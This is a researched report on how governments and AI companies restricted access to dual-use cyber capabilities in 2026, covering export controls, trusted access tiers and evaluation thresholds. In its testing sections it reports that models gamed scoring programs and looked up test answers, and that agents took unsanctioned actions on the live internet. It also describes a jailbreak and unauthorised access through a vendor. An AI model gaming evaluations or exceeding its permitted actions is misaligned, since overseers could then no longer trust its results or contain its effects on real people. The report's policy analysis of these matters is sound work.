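# Government roles in controlling access to dual-use AI capabilities

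## Dangerous capabilities and the points where access can be controlled

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can be used for both protection and attack. The leading example is finding flaws in software, and help with biological and chemical work raises a similar problem. Access control is any rule or technical measure that determines who may use a model or which of its abilities they may use. AI companies have mostly set these rules themselves, but the US government has taken a growing part since the spring of 2026. It has tested models before release, asked to see them early, and placed two models under export control for eighteen days in June.

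States have long licensed the export of dual-use goods such as sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, now under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, likens advanced models to these goods. Unlike the buyer of a laser, however, most users of an AI model never possess it. They send requests over the internet to computers that the company runs, so someone can grant or refuse them access at several points.

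### One skill, two uses

Suppose a program opens files from strangers without checking their length. A file that is too long may overwrite other data in the computer's memory and let the sender run commands on the computer. Programmers call such a flaw a vulnerability. To find it, a person or an AI model searches the code for a missing check, then gives the program a test file to see whether it crashes. Defenders and attackers do the same work up to this point. The defender then writes a patch, which repairs the flaw, while the attacker writes an exploit, which uses it to break in. Defenders often write working exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious.

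This overlap became an urgent policy problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April. According to Just Security's analysis *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its ability to exploit vulnerabilities was more alarming. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, and turning a flaw into a working attack has taken experts time and money. Mythos could do it unaided, potentially within minutes or hours, while organisations often take weeks or months to install an existing patch. The vulnerability count is Anthropic's own, but the British government's AI testing institute independently judged the model a "step up" over the other most capable models of the day.

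It is hard to say in general whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a skill. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and asked how progress in AI might change each one. For example, attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders can watch their own networks and decide how to build them. Lohn found that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, but called the individual evaluations preliminary. On this view, the useful aim is to shift the balance towards defence, wherever it now stands.

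Restricting access is one way to give defenders an advantage, because they get the model first and can repair the vulnerabilities they find before attackers have anything comparable. Policy researchers call this differential access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* applies the term to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. How well it works will depend on who the attackers are. Lohn lists states, criminals, terrorists, political hackers, thrill seekers and disloyal insiders. Withholding a model hinders a thrill seeker who relies on public tools more than it hinders a state with its own hackers and AI laboratories.

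As Just Security argues, a head start is also unusually useful in cyber because defenders can use the model to patch at scale almost as readily as attackers can use it to hack. A vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update, so a few weeks' lead in biology may help much less.

### Five points of control

Control can begin with hardware, well before anyone uses a model. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips and run them on similar hardware. Governments have their most direct control here because they can require a licence to export advanced chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. Chipmakers and data-centre owners control access from day to day, but whether they can withdraw it later depends on what they sold. A chipmaker cannot recall a chip that is already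 abroad, whereas a data-centre owner can cut off a customer who rents computing by the hour. Chip controls are imprecise because the same chips are used for drug design, translation and hacking.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model without its maker and retrain it to remove its refusals. While the weights stay on the company's servers, the company can control who uses the model. Once the company publishes them or a thief copies them, nobody can, and no later order can restore that control. Yet the federal framework of August covers only closed-source models, people briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), so the US review scheme leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. How much this omission matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Just Security noted that Chinese companies, several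 of which publish their weights, have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months.

With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and users receive only its answers, so the company can close one account, bar a whole country or turn the model off altogether within hours. Anthropic received the June export-control directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and announced the same day that it was removing two models for all users, although the directive concerned only foreign nationals. Access can be restored almost as quickly. Anthropic planned to begin restoring it the day after the controls ended, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The main weakness of hosted access is that a company can exclude only the people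 it can identify. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security.

A company can also block a single ability while leaving the model running. It does this with filters, often smaller models, that read each request and answer and stop those that resemble, say, an attempt to write an exploit. The company can turn each ability on or off for each customer at any time. A trusted access programme can work this way, for example by letting a vetted security firm use the model to write exploits while blocking everyone else from doing so.

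A filter acts on the words of a request, but a defender's words may be the same as an attacker's. Many users complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic sold to the general public, were too broad, while the government worried that they were too weak. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. As Anthropic understood it, the one behind the June directive essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, a request defenders make every day.

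Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. It reported that government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected that someone eventually would. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to monitor for the rest. The company gave this account while trying to get the product back on sale, and the government's letter contained no specifics to compare with it.

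The last point of control is the output, meaning the code, list of flaws or instructions that the model produces. The company can block an answer before delivery, but nobody can take it back afterwards. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks, but this does not recover outputs already delivered. A rival can even copy the ability itself by collecting answers in bulk and training its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Once an exploit has been delivered, access control no longer helps, and the only remedy is to patch the flaw it depends on, which makes it useless against the repaired systems.

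### What a government can do

The AI company controls most of these access points, except for chips. A government that wants to change access at one of them must persuade or compel the company, and American officials tried both in 2026.

The government's lightest role is testing. Officials measure a model's capabilities to inform a decision about access, but as testers they don't make that decision. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, does much of this work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements.

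A government may also want to use the model itself. As an early user, it can search its own networks for flaws before outsiders have the same tool, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An early user can easily become a gatekeeper as well, helping to decide which organisations get access next. These organisations, which companies and officials call trusted partners, may use a restricted model before its general release. The White House seems to have sought this gatekeeping role before it had any formal scheme. Just Security cited reports from that spring that the administration was opposing Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations to Glasswing.

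A licensor has more power, because the act in question is unlawful until the licensor permits it. Executive Order 14409, the president's order of 2 June on advanced AI, states that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing of new models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of them to put Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export control by letter. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's new review system "de facto" licensing, the critics' term for a formally voluntary process that companies cannot in practice refuse.

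The coordinator of repairs handles the software flaws that the models find. If a dozen companies scan the same software, they will report many of the same flaws to the same few maintainers, who need to know which to fix first. The order directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that would divide up the scanning, confirm the flaws and rank the repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client alert from the law firm K&L Gates. In its announcement, the White House (2026) promised patching at unprecedented speed and scale, but the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget.

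Prosecution comes last, after someone has misused AI. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecution punishes misuse without restricting access, so it depends on identifying and arresting the culprit. Lohn observes that cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them.

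One government can hold several of these roles at once without reconciling them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that in June the Pentagon had Anthropic on a blacklist, treating its technology as too dangerous for the government's own use, while the Commerce Department had the company under controls, treating the same technology as too dangerous for foreigners. Earlier in the year, several agencies, including CAISI, were testing Mythos despite a presidential directive to stop using Anthropic's products.

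### Arguments over a public role

The usual case for government involvement starts with the harm that releasing a model can do to third parties who had no say in the decision, such as a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack. Governments also hold classified information about threats, since their intelligence agencies can enter rivals' networks and learn what adversaries can do and intend to do. Finally, only law can bind unwilling companies, which matters because one developer's safeguards achieve little if another sells the same capability without them.

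However, official review is slow, and a delay can keep a model from defenders as well as attackers. Political favouritism can also influence who gets access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Finally, states attack as well as defend, so an agency that learns of a flaw may prefer to keep it secret for use in its own operations. This worry applies in the United States, where the director of the National Security Agency, an electronic-intelligence service, decides which models fall under the June order.

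Some parties accept arguments from both sides. Anthropic objected to the June directive but, in the same statement, supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

### The events of 2026 in outline

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected partners.
- **2 June:** President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government previews of models with advanced cyber abilities.
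- **12 June:** The Commerce Department puts Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control. Anthropic disables both for all customers.
- **30 June:** The department lifts the controls, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.
- **9 July:** A briefing by the Congressional Research Service lists proposals already before lawmakers, among them a bill to require testing of certain models before release and a draft bill on security testing of frontier models.
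- **August:** The White House completes its framework for the previews and, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), shows it only to participating companies. It is still unpublished on 13 October.
- **29 September:** Trump and leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, described by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

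## How AI companies restrict access themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a trusted access programme. Vetted customers give up anonymity and accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals. The government requested some of the limits, such as those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but the companies designed the access tiers, wrote the terms and run most of the checks.

### From application to withdrawal

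Companies start by judging for themselves what a model can do. OpenAI grades its models under an internal risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, whose upper grades are High and Critical. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, High for cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, reached Critical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

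The company then sorts users into tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which have been in force since 6 October 2026. All three include Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and each higher tier has looser cyber filters.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
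| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for more at the higher tiers because an applicant's identity reveals little about how they plan to use the model. A firm that tests clients' security by breaking into their systems can offer, for example, a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without such a credential can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and a recent report or client reference.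 Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the top tier.

Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm needs a second approval to serve clients, and those clients may not prompt the model or see its raw answers. These limits also leave less material for anyone trying to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier. It also requires multi-factor login and frequent replacement of access keys, because anyone who stole a customer's key would have the same access as the customer.

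After enrolling a customer, a company relaxes its filters and monitors the customer more closely. Anthropic keeps enrolled customers' data by default to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. OpenAI combines monitoring with identity checks and signed legal statements, and since September it has required individual members to use hardware security keys.

Besides the filters outside the model, there is a second barrier: the model's own training to refuse certain requests. OpenAI compared their effects using an in-house set of requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. With the ordinary filters on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them. Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two vetted tiers, removes those filters, but this raised the figure only to 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available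 only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Nearly all the extra access for the most sensitive work therefore comes from using a different model, whose training provides little further protection if the vetting has let in the wrong person.

The last step is withdrawing access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days.

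### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to a far smaller group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners at the launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it returned.

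The choice of partners reflects how software spreads, since a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs the update, including organisations that never use the model. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers have patched both.

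By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Repairs came much more slowly than reports. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to open-source maintainers had a fix by early June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details.

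The June count came when the project was only two months old, and finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, according to the convention Anthropic describes. The security firm VulnCheck counted again after five months and found only 202 fixes. Another 2,096 flaws had been reported to maintainers but had no confirmed repair, and about nine-tenths of the findings had not reached a maintainer. Partners may have done better at repairing their own private code, but outsiders cannot count those repairs.

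### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, it announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted to use objective criteria and, over time, to replace manual decisions with automated checks.

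OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of the access levels as they stood in May. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, also builds the live-site attack and verifies it on a local test server.

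OpenAI says its safeguards still block users from exploiting other people's systems, but it cannot tell from a request alone who owns the live site a user wants to exploit. The company has to rely on what it learned when it vetted the user and on noticing later if the user lied.

OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider package of models, security tools and partner services, the same spring, and added the Blue and Red tiers in August. By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That day the company committed $1 billion over six months to operators with few resources, including water utilities, local governments and community banks. The Next Web pointed out that this commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI later said it would approve every verified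 government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price.

OpenAI also reports repairs from a review of 65 open-source projects with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings, 661 patches produced and 458 accepted by maintainers, so about a quarter of the findings have led to an accepted fix. That share is far higher than Glasswing's, but the comparison is a poor test of whether wide access works better than narrow access, because OpenAI counted a selected group of projects in which experts checked the findings and the team wrote patches before approaching the maintainers. This extra work probably explains more of the result than the number of people with access.

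### Choosing how wide to go

A narrow access programme is easier to monitor and concentrates help where one fix protects many people. A wide one reaches defenders the AI company would not have thought to invite, but it also creates more chances to admit an impostor. Which is better depends on how dangerous the model is and what its users can do with it.

Policy researchers had already built a scheme on that idea in 2025. Their version of differential access has three settings:

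- **Promote Access** suits low-risk capabilities. The developer offers them openly and may subsidise defenders who are slow to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** covers the middle. The developer verifies customers and controls which abilities each one receives.
- **Deny by Default** reserves the most dangerous capabilities for a few defenders under strict vetting and continuous monitoring. At the extreme, only the developer and governments have access.

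To pick a setting, a developer first assesses what the model can do, including what others might build on top of it. The developer then chooses a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source libraries, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It rates each candidate on maturity, meaning the ability to handle the capability securely, and on criticality, meaning how much others depend on the candidate. A potentially high-risk model might go to software suppliers and security companies but not to small businesses.

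Access is hardest to decide for organisations that are critical but have immature security, such as a small water utility. Giving the utility a powerful model may be unsafe, but giving it nothing leaves its customers exposed. The researchers suggest working through trusted service providers or offering simpler tools built from the model. They wrote mainly for developers and gave government a supporting role, such as paying start-ups to build defences for critical infrastructure. In their most restrictive example, the government might run the model itself and simulate state-grade attacks on other organisations, which would learn their weaknesses without getting access to the model.

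At its launch, Glasswing was close to Deny by Default, while OpenAI's programme was a form of Manage Access. The two have since become more alike. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its October rules let an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. Glasswing's members are moving into the Specialized Access tier.

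### Who got in and who was left out

The narrow design failed almost immediately to keep unauthorized users out. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a group that had used Mythos Preview continuously since its release and still had access in late April. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks.

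An Anthropic spokesperson said that the breach stayed within the vendor's environment and affected none of Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. There is no sign that anyone copied the model weights, but unvetted people used the model for about two weeks. Restricting access to a short list of partners did not stop them from getting in through a supplier. Anthropic now requires background checks and company-controlled devices in its two upper tiers, but it accepts the customer's own attestation that these are in place.

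The other complaint was about who had been left out. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most are very large. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had underrepresented the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors.

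The June expansion helped widen access outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. But foreign members' access proved less dependable than American members'. After that month's export controls, Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations that the government had approved, while Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other partners at home and abroad.

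Small operators may need resources more than they need an account. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that critical infrastructure organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time for cyber defence. A town's water utility with one technician gains little from a longer list of flaws. OpenAI has responded with a pilot that pairs Daybreak access with training and hands-on help for public bodies and water systems, starting in the United States. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), although the support comes as usage credits.

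### Anthropic's pause on general release

All these tiers depend on the public version of a model being safe to sell. If its filters fail, an attacker can get the restricted abilities by buying a subscription instead of applying for access. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it did not yet have filters strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

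In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which it thought were not yet good enough for more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei adds that the company had pushed back some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

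Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that this six-week delay leaves current models on sale. Johnson's article wrongly attributes the six weeks to the release pause, which depends on the quality of the filters. Anthropic itself judges that quality. Amodei hopes the example will put pressure on the rest of the industry, but nothing obliges competitors to follow it.

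## How governments test models and set the threshold for control

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide when a model is too dangerous to sell to everyone. A government that wants to restrict a model, or just to see it early, needs its own test to determine which models its rule covers. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), publish some of their test results. Since June, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US agencies have also been responsible for a classified test.

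### How a cyber test works

Most tests of hacking skill give the model a system to break into. In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness that the model must exploit. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would typically need, from under a year for an apprentice task to ten years or more for an expert one. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must chain many steps together. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and taking over the network requires 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model can break in from outside.

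The tester connects the model to software that runs its commands and returns the results. CAISI gives its test agents a command line and Python. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI has also given models open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. In July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people. AISI now requires a justification for connecting a test to the internet.

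The tester also sets a budget, usually in tokens, and a number of attempts. Larger budgets once made little difference because models got stuck early, but AISI and the company Irregular found that recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, in which larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity. A model may therefore score low only because it ran out of tokens.

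Scoring is mostly automatic. A model passes a capture-the-flag task by finding the flag, and on a cyber range it earns credit for each step it completes. But models can fool the scoring program. In one CAISI task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the program recorded a success. Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted some kind of cheating, so AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing capability scores.

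Comparing models with human experts makes their scores easier to interpret outside the test. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and estimated times for the rest. It could then say, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May this measure had nearly stopped working, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more of expert time, on every attempt, and the suite had no tasks longer than 12 hours.

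### Results for Mythos Preview and later models

AISI published detailed results for Mythos Preview in April. In May, it published results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release.

| Model and month | Test | Attempts and token limit | Result |
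|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 5 per task, 50 million | 73% success |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 10, 100 million | 3 full solutions, 22 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), May | The Last Ones | 10, 100 million | 6 full solutions |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), May | Cooling Tower, an industrial range | 10, 100 million | 3 full solutions |
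| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 10, 100 million | 3 full solutions |
| Kimi K3, July | The Last Ones | 10, 100 million | 1 full solution, 17 steps on average |

No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was given access. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

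The May results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* show that a score applies only to the version of a model that was tested. The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. Some of that rise could be luck, since two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-attempt comparisons. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so it probably was better. A government that tested only the April version would have underestimated the model.

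CAISI (2026) also reported Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never reached the most serious outcome, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

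Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fully solved The Last Ones range once, after four publicly sold closed models had already solved it. AISI estimated this summer that leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A fixed threshold that covers only the best closed models today may therefore soon cover open ones too.

### Why a threshold must fix the number of attempts

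If a model breaks into a test system in 5 per cent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 - 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. An attacker who needs one success and can make 50 attempts would find this model very useful. A tester who stops after five attempts has only a 23 per cent chance of seeing it succeed.

A rule that covers any model "able to break into" the system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number of attempts. Evaluators account for attempts with a measure called pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. On tasks like the one above, the same model would score about 5 per cent at pass@1 and 92 per cent at pass@50.

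Real attempts may not be independent. A model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19 also averages 5 per cent, but more attempts would not raise its score. Failure is also riskier on a live network, where the first failed attempt may alert the defenders. An attacker searching a copy of some software at home can fail 49 times unnoticed.

The budget for each attempt matters for the same reason. Fifty attempts that each used 100 million tokens would cost at least $125,000 at Anthropic's original price for Mythos Preview, before any discount, which a state could easily afford but a teenager probably could not. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, since this shows what both rich and poor attackers could do.

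Whether a model crosses the threshold can also depend on the scoring rule. Kimi K3 would cross a threshold of one full solution of The Last Ones in ten attempts, but it would not cross a threshold set at an average of 20 steps. If the required average were 25 steps, the April version of Mythos Preview would not cross it either, although it solved the whole range three times.

### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

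Section 3(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, none of whom has a veto. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model exceeds it, or both. A developer may ask for a decision on a model still in development, and a model that qualifies becomes eligible for a government preview of up to 30 days.

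The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline and creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore cannot use the order to demand the scores.

A White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the agencies had met their deadline, but the public still does not know the threshold. IAPS had pointed out that the order did not settle how the government would decide which models qualify, and the Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. Outsiders cannot check for such gaps without knowing the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring rule.

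### Thresholds on training compute

A government could avoid much of this difficulty by basing its threshold on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

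A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the estimate does not depend on luck, the tester's budget or a secret set of tasks. But it is a weak indicator of hacking ability. A very large model might be good mainly at translation, while a smaller one trained on a stronger model's answers might be able to write exploits. Training compute also does not reflect how much a user spends on running the model, which can change the result considerably. The two versions of Mythos Preview probably differed little in total training compute, yet AISI found a clear difference in what they could do.

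Compute is therefore a better basis for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to restrict. A government could require every model above a certain size to take the cyber test and base any limits on the result. It would still need a way to require the test for smaller models that show unexpected skill.

### Secret tests and checkable evidence

Governments have good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Cybench, a public test, consists of old competition challenges, and many competitors have posted their solutions online. When CAISI searched its records in 2025, it found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer in three cases and OpenAI's earlier o3 model in one. Developers may also train on public tasks, deliberately or not, which raises a model's score without making it more skilled. CAISI now uses a partly private version of another test, CVE-Bench. A realistic test may also contain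 attack methods or unrepaired flaws that would help criminals if the government published them.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks, but much less to the rules of the test. A government can publish the number of attempts, the token limit and the pass mark without revealing any flaws. AISI publishes most of these details for its own tests. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected in August to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review.

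The US government may be publishing less about its model tests. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and publish where possible. CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment a month later, so any ban was not total. But that assessment covered a Chinese competitor's model, which is probably easier for Washington to discuss in public than an unreleased American one.

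*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy paper published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, contains the most developed proposal for outside checking. It interprets the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether each model meets it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

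This would add time and cost, according to the paper, but it would allow a second opinion without making the tasks public. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government. The Defense Department would appoint them, and it is also the parent department of the NSA, which wants to use the models itself. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already testing Mythos, partly to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be a stronger check.

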